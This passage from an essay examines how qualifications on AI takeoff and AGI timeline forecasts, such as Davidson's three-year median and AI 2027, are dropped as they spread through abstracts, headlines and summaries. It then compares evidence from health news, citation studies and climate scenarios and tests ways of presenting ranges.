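The 2022 survey also contained something close to a takeoff forecast, which Harari and colleagues didn't use. AI Impacts asked people to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would follow within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty. This is roughly Bostrom's interval, and the median answers imply that the chance of completing it reaches 50% somewhere between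 two and thirty years.

### Eighty per cent, then 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

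In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Conditional on AGI arriving by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The heading omits the condition, giving 2050 as the experts' median right after the statement that a majority of them think AGI will arrive this century. A reader would take this to mean a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The body of the post includes the condition but doesn't multiply the two probabilities, which would give about 40%.

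| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Chance over all cases (× 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%. A 50% chance overall corresponds to 62.5% in the conditional column, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. Quoting the conditional median without its condition makes AGI appear about seven years earlier.

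The 40% is approximate because it is the product of two medians, and the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

| Forecaster | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The first two medians multiply to 40%, but the median of the forecasters' own combined probabilities is 50%. Other sets of answers with the same two medians give less than 40%. The product of the medians equals the median combined probability if the forecasters rank in the same order on both questions. They probably come close to doing so, since people who are surest of AGI tend to expect it soonest, but checking this requires the individual answers.

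Respondents to the AI Impacts survey divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean answers add up to 99% because of rounding, but the medians add up to only 60%, so reading the five medians together as a forecast leaves 40% of the probability unassigned.

Forecasters and the people who survey them can make mistakes too. In another question, the institute asked panelists to estimate what percentage of the panel would later choose "rapid", rather than "slow" or "moderate", to describe AI progress by 2030. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. That share and the probability can differ greatly. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Her probability-weighted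 average for the share is about 30%, but the share she thinks most likely is 5%. The institute corrected the wording and maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

The same panel is producing more two-part forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The panel then answered further questions assuming such an event happens, so each of those answers also needs to be multiplied by the probability of the event before anyone quotes it alone.

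### From weather to takeoff

The experiments measure whether people understand a range, but a takeoff range may itself be wrong. People see hundreds of weather forecasts a year and find out the next day whether they were right. Forecasters also use past errors to improve their ranges. The National Hurricane Center, for example, sets the size of its forecast cone each year from its errors over the previous five years. Takeoff ranges have no such record, so a reader who understands that 80% of the probability lies between two numbers can still go wrong by trusting them as much as a weather forecast.

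The IPCC results seem the safest to apply to takeoff forecasts. Like takeoff forecasts, climate projections describe a single future, decades away, that readers can't check against experience, and the misreading appeared in every country tested. The confusion between win probability and vote share should also carry over, since it requires only two percentages on the same page and doesn't depend on knowing about politics. The temperature experiments are a weaker guide to how many readers would misread a takeoff chart. A third of participants mistook a bar for a high and low temperature, partly because weather forecasts usually show those. Takeoff charts have no familiar format to confuse readers, but their readers are also less likely to notice a mistake.

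People's probabilities for unfamiliar events also depend on how the question is asked. In the FAQ, Grace describes a test by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than under the usual question. Grace doubts that the effect would replicate and notes that only one group has reported it. If even a small part of it is real, a reader's sense of what "a 5% chance" of an unprecedented event means may depend heavily on which other risks the writer mentions.

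The experiments cover conditional forecasts least. None of the weather, election or climate studies described here asked participants to combine "if this happens" with "then half the time by 2050", so the evidence that people drop conditions comes from cases such as the institute's heading. Researchers could test readers directly and cheaply by showing them Davidson's abstract and asking for the chance that takeoff lasts longer than ten years. Davidson's forecast puts that chance at 20%, which readers can't work out from the abstract.

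## Where the qualifications are dropped: the cases compared

Davidson's three years, the year 2027, Forethought's 60%, the five weeks and Christiano's warning all reached the public without some of their qualifications. The table shows where a qualification was first dropped in each case.

| Figure | Type of number | Where a qualification first went missing | Resulting misreading | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
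| Three years from 20% to 100% automation | Median of a simulation, for takeoffs that finish by 2100 | The report's abstract, which has no range | AI will take over all jobs in about three years | None found |
| AI 2027 | The year its lead author thought most likely | The title | The authors were sure of 2027 and then postponed it | A post in January 2026, new website settings and a paragraph on uncertainty |
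| 60% chance of three years' progress in one | Authors' judgement, assuming AI already does all of a company's research | Davidson's revision, which cut repeated caveats | A statistical finding that an explosion is likely | Davidson removed "exactly" from his advertisement for the paper |
| A year of progress in five weeks | Speed at the end of a 17-month calculation with three conditions | The paper's main text, which calls software progress "AI progress" | All AI progress will run at this pace once AI does the research | None found |
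| High risk of AI takeover within three years | One researcher's judgement of a risk | Newspapers | Hinton predicts that AI will kill us in three years | None found |

Almost every retelling kept the numbers. The retellings left out information readers needed to interpret them, such as the range around Davidson's median, the conditions on the five-week figure, or the fact that Christiano was speaking.

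The newspapers that covered AI 2027 in January 2026 also added a delay that came from comparing two kinds of number. A reader can sometimes recover a missing range from the original report, but no report contained this delay.

### Losses before publication

In two of the five cases, the qualification was already missing from the most visible part of the original. Davidson put the condition that full automation happens by 2100 in a footnote to a table heading, where few people who quote the median will look.

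One of his ranges also lost its lower limit between the draft and the published version. Astral Codex Ten quotes the draft as putting the time from human-level AI to superintelligence at 1 to 12 months, while the published summary gives "less than a year".

The AI 2027 team was also imprecise about which statistic its year represented. A comment under *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* quotes the footnote on the scenario's front page, which describes the story as showing "something like our mode". More than a year after publication, Lifland, one of the authors, told AXRP that the team had tried to write what it thought most likely, and that "we could debate" whether this meant the median or the mode. It isn't surprising, then, that reporters compared the year with a median.

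### Press releases and health news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) measured the same process on a larger scale in health news. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, they collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. They recorded where a release or story went further than the article by advising readers to change their behaviour, claiming a cause when the study had found only a correlation, or applying animal research to people.

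| Overstatement | Share of press releases | Share of news stories if the release overstated | Share of news stories if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For claims about causes, 92 stories followed overstated releases and 169 followed faithful ones. Applying the rates in the table gives about 75 overstated stories in the first group and 30 in the second. So roughly 70% of the overstated stories followed an overstated release, and journalists or their editors introduced the overstatement in the other 30%. Press offices are responsible for somewhat less than 70%, because some of those stories would have overstated the result anyway.

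Overstated press releases didn't clearly get more news coverage. For claims about causes, 57% of the overstated releases led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This study can't prove that releases cause bad stories, since an exciting result may tempt both press officers and journalists to overstate it. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*, with 312 releases from nine British press offices. Before publication, they gave one group of releases suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a second group a suggested sentence explaining whether the study could show causation, a third group both, and a fourth group neither. The press offices rejected about 40% of the suggested changes. The researchers then examined 2,257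 news items without knowing which group each release was in.

The randomised comparison found only small effects. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news items when the researchers had been assigned to suggest better wording and 52% when they hadn't. A statement about causation appeared in 15% of items in the first group and 10% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial couldn't detect much because many releases in the comparison groups already used cautious wording.

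Comparing releases by their final content gives much larger differences, though these are correlations because the press offices decided what to print. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time after a well-worded release and 32% after a poorly worded one. When the release had no explicit caveat about causation, none of the news items had one, and when it did, 20% of the items repeated it. Releases with caveats got no less coverage.

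Press officers seem to have learned from this research. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that overstated causal claims in press releases became less common after the 2014 study. They think most exaggeration is unintentional and comes from trying to be clear and have an impact.

These studies would miss one kind of omission found in the takeoff cases. Sumner and colleagues treated the journal article as the standard, so an article would count as faithful even if its own abstract left out the range, as Davidson's does. The closest equivalent to a press release among the takeoff cases is GovAI's web summary of the intelligence explosion paper. It omits one of the main obstacles, which Infocom's writer had to find elsewhere.

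### Numbers that spread by citation

Specialists pass on unsupported claims too. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) traces one belief about a muscle disease, inclusion body myositis, through 242 papers and 675 citations. The belief was that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, is produced in patients' muscles and damages them. Papers with evidence against the belief were rarely cited, while papers with no data of their own repeated it. Some papers cited a hypothesis as if it were fact. The same distortions appeared in applications for research funding.

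A closer parallel to a takeoff headline is the claim that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced the two numbers through 3,693 documents. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths ended in a document that had no supporting data or didn't contain the number. The researchers also recalculated the shares from the available data, and found that irrigation accounted for 18% to 50% of the two main grains they studied and 45% to 90% of water withdrawals.

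In 9% of the citation paths, someone had turned a cautious statement into a definite one, for example by citing "40–45%" as "40%". In about 8%, a definite claim became a cautious one, so retelling doesn't always make a claim stronger. The Chinese articles that added "in extreme cases" to the five-week figure also made the claim more cautious.

Some authors cited the irrigation figure for water withdrawn, much of which flows back into rivers, as the amount consumed. Alexander made the same kind of error by changing tasks to jobs. Such errors are harder to spot than a missing range because the sentence still looks complete.

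The oldest original source that Puy and colleagues found for the 40% figure was a projection that irrigation would need to provide 40% of the grain supply in 2000, given assumptions about land and yields. Only one document in the network cites it, so it probably did little to spread the number.

The citation chains for the takeoff figures are far shorter than those for irrigation. Most of the people who repeated the takeoff figures had Davidson's draft, the intelligence explosion paper or a news report of it in front of them, so they could have checked. The irrigation chains show what may happen to "three years" if people spend another twenty years citing one another for it.

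### Summaries written by machines

Many people now learn about research from summaries written by language models. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 such summaries from ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the quantity ("many patients" becoming "patients"), moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. This is a strict test, and a broad conclusion can be justified, but someone who asks for a summary wants the researchers' own conclusion.

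They also compared machine and expert summaries of the same 100 medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries. The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which readers could misread as a ratio of probabilities. Odds and probabilities differ when an outcome is common. If 20% of the expert summaries had broad conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the machine summaries did, or 2.7 times as many.

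Asking for accuracy usually made the summaries worse. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions in the original.

| Model | Broad conclusions with a simple request | Broad conclusions when asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the rates may be out of date, but later work suggests the problem persists. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tests three models on medical notes, where "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can lead to different treatment. When the models distorted the uncertainty, they almost always turned a hedged statement into a definite one. A more guarded prompt helped, unlike the request for accuracy in the earlier study, but summaries written with that prompt still scored only 56 to 63 out of 100 for preserving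 uncertainty.

*Sci2Pol* (2025) tested models that write policy briefs from scientific papers and found that strong models often accepted an overstated claim as fully supported. An official who asks a model to check a briefing against its source may therefore be wrongly told that the source supports it.

A model may also see only the abstract if the full paper is behind a paywall. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate how confidently the main result was stated in different sections of about 14,000 articles. In six of the eight journals, the discussion was the least confidently worded section. In the humanities and social science journals, the abstract and discussion were about equally confident in their wording. The study used one model and one publisher, and did not compare the ratings with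 human judgements. Still, a model that read only Davidson's abstract would have no range to report.

Language models may also be affecting how abstracts are written. *SciZoom* (2026) compares machine learning abstracts written before and after language models became common. Words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent, while the frequency of words such as "prove" and "outperform" barely changed. Researchers using models to polish their text could explain this, but so could fashion or competition for space at conferences.

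Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that how much a summary leaves out matters less than whether the reader can recover what is missing. The one-year quotation from Davidson on Good Ventures' page passes this test because the page links to the full interview. The Danish headline about dying in three years fails it because a reader checking it would look for a prediction that Hinton hadn't made.

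None of these studies used takeoff forecasts. Among the takeoff cases, the RAND report is the only retelling known to have relied heavily on language models.

### An epidemic without countermeasures

Modellers in other fields have faced the same problem with much larger audiences. On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures and people didn't change their behaviour. They called that situation unlikely in the same passage, and included it to show what was at stake. The report also had much lower estimates for strict suppression.

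Many people came to know the work for its figure of half a million deaths. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that, with the lockdown that had just begun, British deaths would probably stay below 20,000. Some commentators said he had cut his forecast by more than 95%. He replied publicly the next day that the two numbers were for different conditions, and that without controls he still expected deaths on the scale first estimated.

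The condition was easy to find, so intermediaries bear most of the blame here. The explanation didn't make the lower number right, though, since hospital deaths in the United Kingdom passed 20,000 within a month. That count was fair evidence against the forecast that assumed a lockdown, but it couldn't test the one that assumed no lockdown.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts will face the same difficulty, since they now assume that nobody slows AI down for non-technical reasons. If governments do intervene and takeoff takes longer, critics may say the forecasters were wrong, even though the forecasts did not cover that case.

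### A high-emissions scenario

The climate scenario RCP8.5 came to be misread more gradually, and specialists were responsible for much of the misreading. It is one of four pathways that climate modellers published in 2011 as common inputs for their simulations. The number refers to the extra heating of the planet in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. The scenario reaches that level by combining a large population, slow income growth, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Its developers said that the pathways weren't forecasts.

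RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so researchers, journalists and officials often called it "business as usual". The label implies that the world will follow this path unless it acts, but the IPCC's 2014 report put scenarios without further efforts to limit emissions in a range from RCP6.0, the next pathway down, to RCP8.5 at the top. Keywan Riahi and colleagues had encouraged the label by using it in their 2011 paper describing RCP8.5.

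Writing in *Nature* in January 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting RCP8.5 as the likely outcome, because the large increase in coal use it assumes had become implausible. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario later that year, arguing that total emissions since 2005 had followed it closely. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low. By then, thousands of studies had used the scenario, and nobody could change how all of them had labelled it.

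RCP8.5 is more like AI 2027 than like Davidson's median. With both RCP8.5 and AI 2027, specialists had approved a short name, and people who never read its definition took the name as the forecast. The AI Futures Project has responded faster, within about nine months of publication, but still uses the title.

### Careless readers or quotable numbers

Some intermediaries were plainly careless, which is one explanation for these losses. Newspapers attributed Christiano's warning to Hinton, and a headline gave the five weeks without their conditions, though nothing in the originals excused either error. The Rational Animations script gave Davidson's range, which shows that a careful intermediary can keep the qualifications.

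The other explanation is that authors supply a number that is easy to quote and put the qualifications elsewhere. This fits Davidson's abstract and the title AI 2027 better, since a reporter could quote either exactly and still mislead readers. It also fits the health research, where most overstated stories followed overstated press releases. Authors can do this without intending to mislead, as when Davidson trimmed caveats and the AI 2027 team left the year unrevised.

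The evidence favours the second explanation for missing ranges and for confusion about the type of number. It favours the first for dropped conditions and for estimates attributed to the wrong person. Authors also have more power to fix the problem, since one change to an abstract reaches everyone who later quotes it, whereas they have to ask each newspaper separately for a correction.

These cases can't show how often qualifications are dropped, because they aren't a random sample. All of them are figures that became well known, and people had already complained about the coverage of several. Faithful summaries rarely provoke complaints, so this selection makes retellings look less accurate than they generally are.

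The five figures aren't independent either. Davidson wrote or co-wrote the work behind three of them, and the acknowledgments of his 2023 report thank Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote AI 2027, and Christiano and Korinek for feedback. One small circle produced all five figures, and forecasters with other habits might drop different qualifications, or fewer.

The cases show that a qualification can first be dropped at any stage, and careful tracing can establish at which stage this happened. They can't show whether a range would have reached the public if Davidson's abstract had included one. The closest evidence is the press release trial, in which only one story in five repeated a caveat from the release.

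## Ways of presenting takeoff results and how well they work

People will sometimes drop careful wording when they repeat a result, but including it takes authors little effort. Researchers have tested some ways of showing uncertainty on members of the public, using examples about buses, weather or laboratory measurements. Other proposals are based only on reasoning about cases such as Davidson's abstract and AI 2027.

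### Tested: ranges, counts and dots

The weather experiments support giving a range, but it is less clear whether the range should come before the median. The argument for putting it first is that readers who see "three years" straight away may pay little attention to what follows. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) compared four kinds of chart with and without a line marking the mean, and the researchers similarly expected the line to make people discount the uncertainty.

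The evidence doesn't settle whether the median or the range should come first. In a pilot experiment on bus times, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, found that people did about as well with the most likely arrival time on display as without it. Garro, Wisbar and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty*, report a workshop with 11 data journalists, one of whom suggested giving the mean first and the range in brackets, so that readers could compare polls more easily. Keeping the median and the range in one sentence probably matters more than their order, because anyone who copies the sentence copies both.

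Takeoff results can be reported as counts instead of percentiles. "One run in ten takes under 0.8 years" means the same as "the 10th percentile is 0.8 years", but the reader doesn't have to know what a percentile is or whether the 10th is at the short or long end. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) cites numerous studies showing that people find it easier to think about individual outcomes than about abstract probabilities. All the runs use the same equations, however, so if the equations are wrong, every run is wrong. An author's personal forecast has no runs to count, so the phrase there should be "a one-in-ten chance".

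A quantile dotplot applies the same idea to a chart. It replaces the usual smooth curve with a fixed number of dots, each standing for an equal share of the probability, so the dots pile up where outcomes are most likely. The version below shows Davidson's simulated takeoffs, turned on its side so the dots run across the page. The positions of dots between his published percentiles are estimates.

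| Length of takeoff (years) | Each dot is one run in twenty, among runs that finish by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | ●●●●●●●●●● |
| 3–6 | ●●●●● |
| 6–9 | ●● |
| 9–12 | ● |
| 12–15 | |
| 15–18 | ● |
| 18–21 | |
| 21–24 | |
| 24–27 | ● |

A reader can count ten of the twenty dots below three years and two above twelve. The reader can also see that the distribution is lopsided, which the range "0.8 to 12.5 years" does not show.

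Fernandes and colleagues tested whether such charts help people decide. They gave each of 408 people one of ten displays of a bus's predicted arrival and asked them, up to 40 times, when they would go to the stop. People earned coins for each extra minute at home or with friends, lost coins for each minute spent waiting, and received a bonus based on their total. By the end, people who saw 50 dots made choices worth about 97% of the best possible payoff on average, five percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Their choices were also more consistent.

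Written probabilities gave uneven results in the same experiment. A sentence saying that the bus had a 60% or 99% chance of coming at a given time or later worked nearly as well as a chart with 20 dots, but the same sentence at 85% was little better than giving no uncertainty at all. Fernandes and colleagues think that one probability can't suit every decision, since missing a bus to lunch matters less than missing one to an important meeting. A takeoff report could instead give the chances for several fixed lengths. Davidson did this in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, putting about 10% on under three months, 25% on under a year, 50% on under three years and 80% on under ten. An official who needs a year to pass a law can use the 25% figure directly.

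The bus results may not carry over fully to takeoff. Participants saw what happened after every choice, and those with the best displays improved by about five percentage points over the experiment. Readers of takeoff estimates won't get that repeated feedback. Quantile dotplots are also unfamiliar. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people found a quantile dotplot fuzzier than a smooth curve. In a second pilot, which explained the chart first, participants ranked the dotplot as more concrete than the curve, so a takeoff dotplot needs at least a line of explanation.

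The number of dots also affects how well a dot chart works. *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, a post on a statistics blog, explains that people can recognise up to about four objects at a glance, so with around 20 dots they can read the ends of the chart without counting. In an earlier test on small screens, charts with many more dots lost their advantage over smooth curves. But each dot in a 20-dot chart represents a 5% chance, so the chart would not show the takeoff of under four months to which Davidson's model gives about a 1% chance.

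*MetaExplorer* (2023) reports that several evaluations favour quantile dotplots over charts of ranges. It also notes that such displays can show only uncertainty that someone has quantified. A dotplot of Davidson's results doesn't show the chance that the equations are wrong, so the chart needs a sentence about it.

### Tested: animated outcomes

Hullman and colleagues tested an animation in which each frame showed one possible outcome, drawn at random. The frames changed every 0.4 seconds, and viewers could pause or step through them. The researchers compared the animation with error bars, which mark a range around an average, and with violin plots, which are wider where outcomes are more likely.

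The animation helped most with questions about two or three quantities. One chart used error bars to show the amounts of two chemicals in samples of sea water, and 96 people estimated how often the second amount would be larger than the first. The correct answer was about 75%, but over half of them gave estimates that were about 50 percentage points too low. People who watched the animation were much more accurate on such questions. For a single quantity, the three displays did about equally well on most questions.

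There is no strong reason to animate a takeoff duration alone, because it is a single quantity. Animation could be more useful for showing durations and dates together. If each frame showed the start and end of takeoff in the same simulated run, viewers would see the duration directly instead of subtracting one median date from another. They would also see that late takeoffs in Davidson's model tend to be slow. This kind of animation would need its own test, since participants in the sea water study could assume that the quantities were independent. Newspapers can't print an animation, and a single frame copied from one would look like a definite forecast.

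### Plausible but untested

A condition stated in the same sentence as the headline number is more likely to be quoted with it, especially if it comes first, so that a writer has to cut it deliberately. The evidence is mixed, since only one of the two articles that reported the five-week figure in detail kept all its conditions.

Counting only runs that reach full automation before 2100 affects the share of slow takeoffs much more than the median duration. According to *Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page on the website for Davidson's model, 89% of runs meet this condition. One in ten of those takes longer than 12.5 years, which is about 9% of all runs. Including the 11% that don't finish in time raises the slow share to about 20%, but raises the median only from 2.9 years to roughly 3.5. An author short of space could therefore leave out the condition when quoting the median, but not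 when describing slow takeoffs.

**Separate figures for the model and the author.** Davidson already puts the model's results and the author's own estimates in separate tables. Forecasters can also state how much they trust the model. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw a forecast chart, either alone or with a line of text giving the forecasters' confidence as low or high, and decided whether to turn off an electrical circuit. Earlier research suggests that people are more cautious when shown both the uncertainty in a forecast and the forecasters' confidence in it. That research is about decisions, but a takeoff author also needs to know whether readers will attribute each number to the right source when they repeat it, which is easier to get wrong with two sets of figures.

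**The mode and the median together.** AI 2027 could have included the sentence "Our lead author thinks 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, but that AGI is as likely to come after 2028 as before." This would have made the later confusion less likely, though the AI Futures Project now publishes both statistics. Interpolating between the percentiles from Davidson's model gives one to two years as the most likely whole-year band for takeoff. "Most likely one to two years" and "about three years" (the median) both fairly describe the same runs, so a report that gives only one should name the statistic. Another drawback of the mode is that it can change if the author groups the results by month instead of by year.

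**Careful defaults on websites.** Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website with a "playground", where visitors can enter their own inputs to Davidson's model. The playground is good for learning what drives the result, but a single run has no range, and with Davidson's best guesses it gives about five years, not three. The results page is a safer place to start because it gives the 89%, the percentiles and a mean of 5.1 years. It also measures the same runs in five ways, including the time between 5% and 20% annual growth in world output. The medians for these measures range from 2.1 to 4.3 years. The AI Futures Project changed its default settings after readers mistook one forecaster's view for another's, which suggests that defaults matter but doesn't show which are best.

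Davidson also describes takeoff by counting back from full automation, which avoids his arbitrary 20% starting point. Ten years before full automation, the median time for AI software to double in efficiency is 2.9 years. Two years before, it is 1.2 years, and one year before, it is about ten weeks. This shows the acceleration better than any single duration does, but nobody living through a takeoff would know how many years were left.

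The website for Davidson's model also shows why a **dated log of changes** would help. Its results page gives a median takeoff of 2.9 years and a median date of 2043 for full automation. Another page, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives 3.6 years and 2045 under the same 2100 condition. One pair probably comes from an earlier run of the simulation, but neither has a date or explanation beside it. A reader who found the pages a month apart could think that Davidson had changed his mind. Each log entry needs only the date, the old and new values, the kind of statistic and the reason for the change. The drawback for the author is that every revision stays visible, and forecasters lose trust when they widen a range.

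### Davidson's abstract, rewritten

Davidson's abstract runs to 188 words and gives one number for the duration. The single sentence below covers the same result.

> Among the model's runs in which AI becomes able to do all cognitive work by 2100, half take less than about three years to go from 20% of that work to all of it. One in ten takes under 0.8 years and one in ten takes over 12.5. These figures ignore delays in putting AI to use.

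This sentence has 46 words, only six more than the one in which Astral Codex Ten reported the result without a range. The phrase "becomes able to do" makes clear that it is about what AI could do. It leaves out the 2020 weighting, the one-year limit in "readily", the runs that don't finish and Davidson's own forecast. It also doesn't explain why takeoff might be that fast, so a sceptical reader has no argument to assess.

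A paragraph can restore most of this.

Davidson simulated how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. In the model, progress comes from computing power, better algorithms and AI's own research. Several of the model's inputs are guesses. AI reaches full automation by 2100 in 89% of the runs. Half of those runs take under about three years, one in ten takes under 0.8 years and one in ten takes over 12.5. The model measures when AI could do the work and leaves out delays in putting it to use. Davidson's own forecast allows for some delays and for sudden jumps in ability. Its median is also three years, but it gives a one-in-ten chance of under four months and the same chance of over twenty years.

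This version is about 50 words shorter than the original, so lack of space doesn't explain the missing range. Davidson used space in his abstract to describe his method, including the estimate that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% system. Researchers would want that number because they are most likely to dispute it. The shorter version also omits the longer durations for AI research and development, and a reader who remembers only one figure will probably still remember three years.

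The table keeps the two forecasts apart.

| From AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all | Model, if full automation comes by 2100 | Davidson's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten is shorter than | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| Half are shorter than | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| One in ten is longer than | 12.5 years | 20 years |
| Allows for deployment delays | No | Partly |

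The conditions are in the table's headings and last row because people often copy a table as an image and crop out any note underneath. A table is the hardest of the three formats to misquote, but it doesn't explain the results and is hard to read out in an interview.

Headlines have room for even less detail. The 11-word headline "AI takeoff could last ten months or twelve years, model suggests" omits the median, both milestones and the condition. It is still better than "AI takeoff in 3 years", because readers can't mistake the duration for a date.

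### Attention and accuracy

AI 2027 drew a far larger audience than a table of percentiles would have. A story with months and characters also gives officials something to plan around. A department can rehearse what it would do if an AI company reported a stolen model in February, which it can't do with a range of estimates. Garro and colleagues found that the need for a clear takeaway also limits how much uncertainty newsrooms show. Their review of about 900 articles from 17 outlets found only 75 charts that visibly displayed uncertainty.

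These are good reasons to write scenarios, but not to leave their likelihood unstated. AI 2027 drew attention, but nobody has shown that its readers planned better than people who read a range. An official who prepares only for a nine-month takeoff may choose badly if it lasts five years. The journalists at the workshop favoured a simple message with the detail beneath it. AI 2027 was arranged this way too, but the sentence about its authors' later medians was in the detail, which most people never read. Anything that would change a reader's plans should be in the simple message, even if everything else goes in a footnote.

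Caveats can also do harm. A minister being warned that AI might become dangerous within months could miss the point if the warning comes with a paragraph about weighting and deployment. But a warning about a fast takeoff can be short and accurate: "Davidson gives a one-in-ten chance that AI goes from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to all of it in under four months." The median isn't needed, because a one-in-ten chance is clearly not the expected outcome. Deployment delays also matter less here, since an AI could be dangerous before many companies use it. A lobbyist arguing for waiting could just as accurately quote the one-in-ten chance that takeoff lasts more than twenty years. Either sentence is fair only if readers can tell that it describes one end of the range.

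A range from ten months to twelve years is wide, but it can still inform a decision. If a government starts drafting a law when AI reaches the 20% milestone and the law takes two years, it comes too late in a fifth to a half of Davidson's simulated takeoffs. A treaty that takes ten years comes too late in more than 80% of them. Davidson's own forecast, which is wider, gives nearly the same results. A government can't learn from the range whether takeoff will last two years or six, but it couldn't learn that from a single figure of "three years" either.

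The objection that the numbers are too weak to publish is harder to answer. Davidson says his estimate of how much a shortage of machines and equipment would limit output is a "wild guess", his assumptions about investment are "hacky", and his personal probabilities are "massively in flux". Reporting "12.5 years" suggests far more precision than these inputs can support. Critics of the Forethought paper made a similar complaint about formal models built on guesses.

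Using words alone would be worse, because people read "likely" and "unlikely" so differently. Rounding works better. By interpolation, about one run in seven takes under a year and about one in seven takes over ten years. These figures are easier to remember than 0.8 and 12.5 and look less exact. An author can also check whether the headline would still hold if one of the guesses changed. "Years, not decades" still holds in Davidson's rerun with a much lower compute requirement, while "three years" drops to 1.7.

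Takeoff estimates need more caution in charts than in sentences. The dots in the bus experiment came from a model fitted to arrival records from the Seattle area, while the dots for takeoff come from ranges that Davidson chose by judgement, yet the two charts look equally reliable. Anyone publishing a takeoff dotplot should therefore state in the title that the dots come from a model with partly guessed inputs, because people are most likely to copy the title along with the picture.
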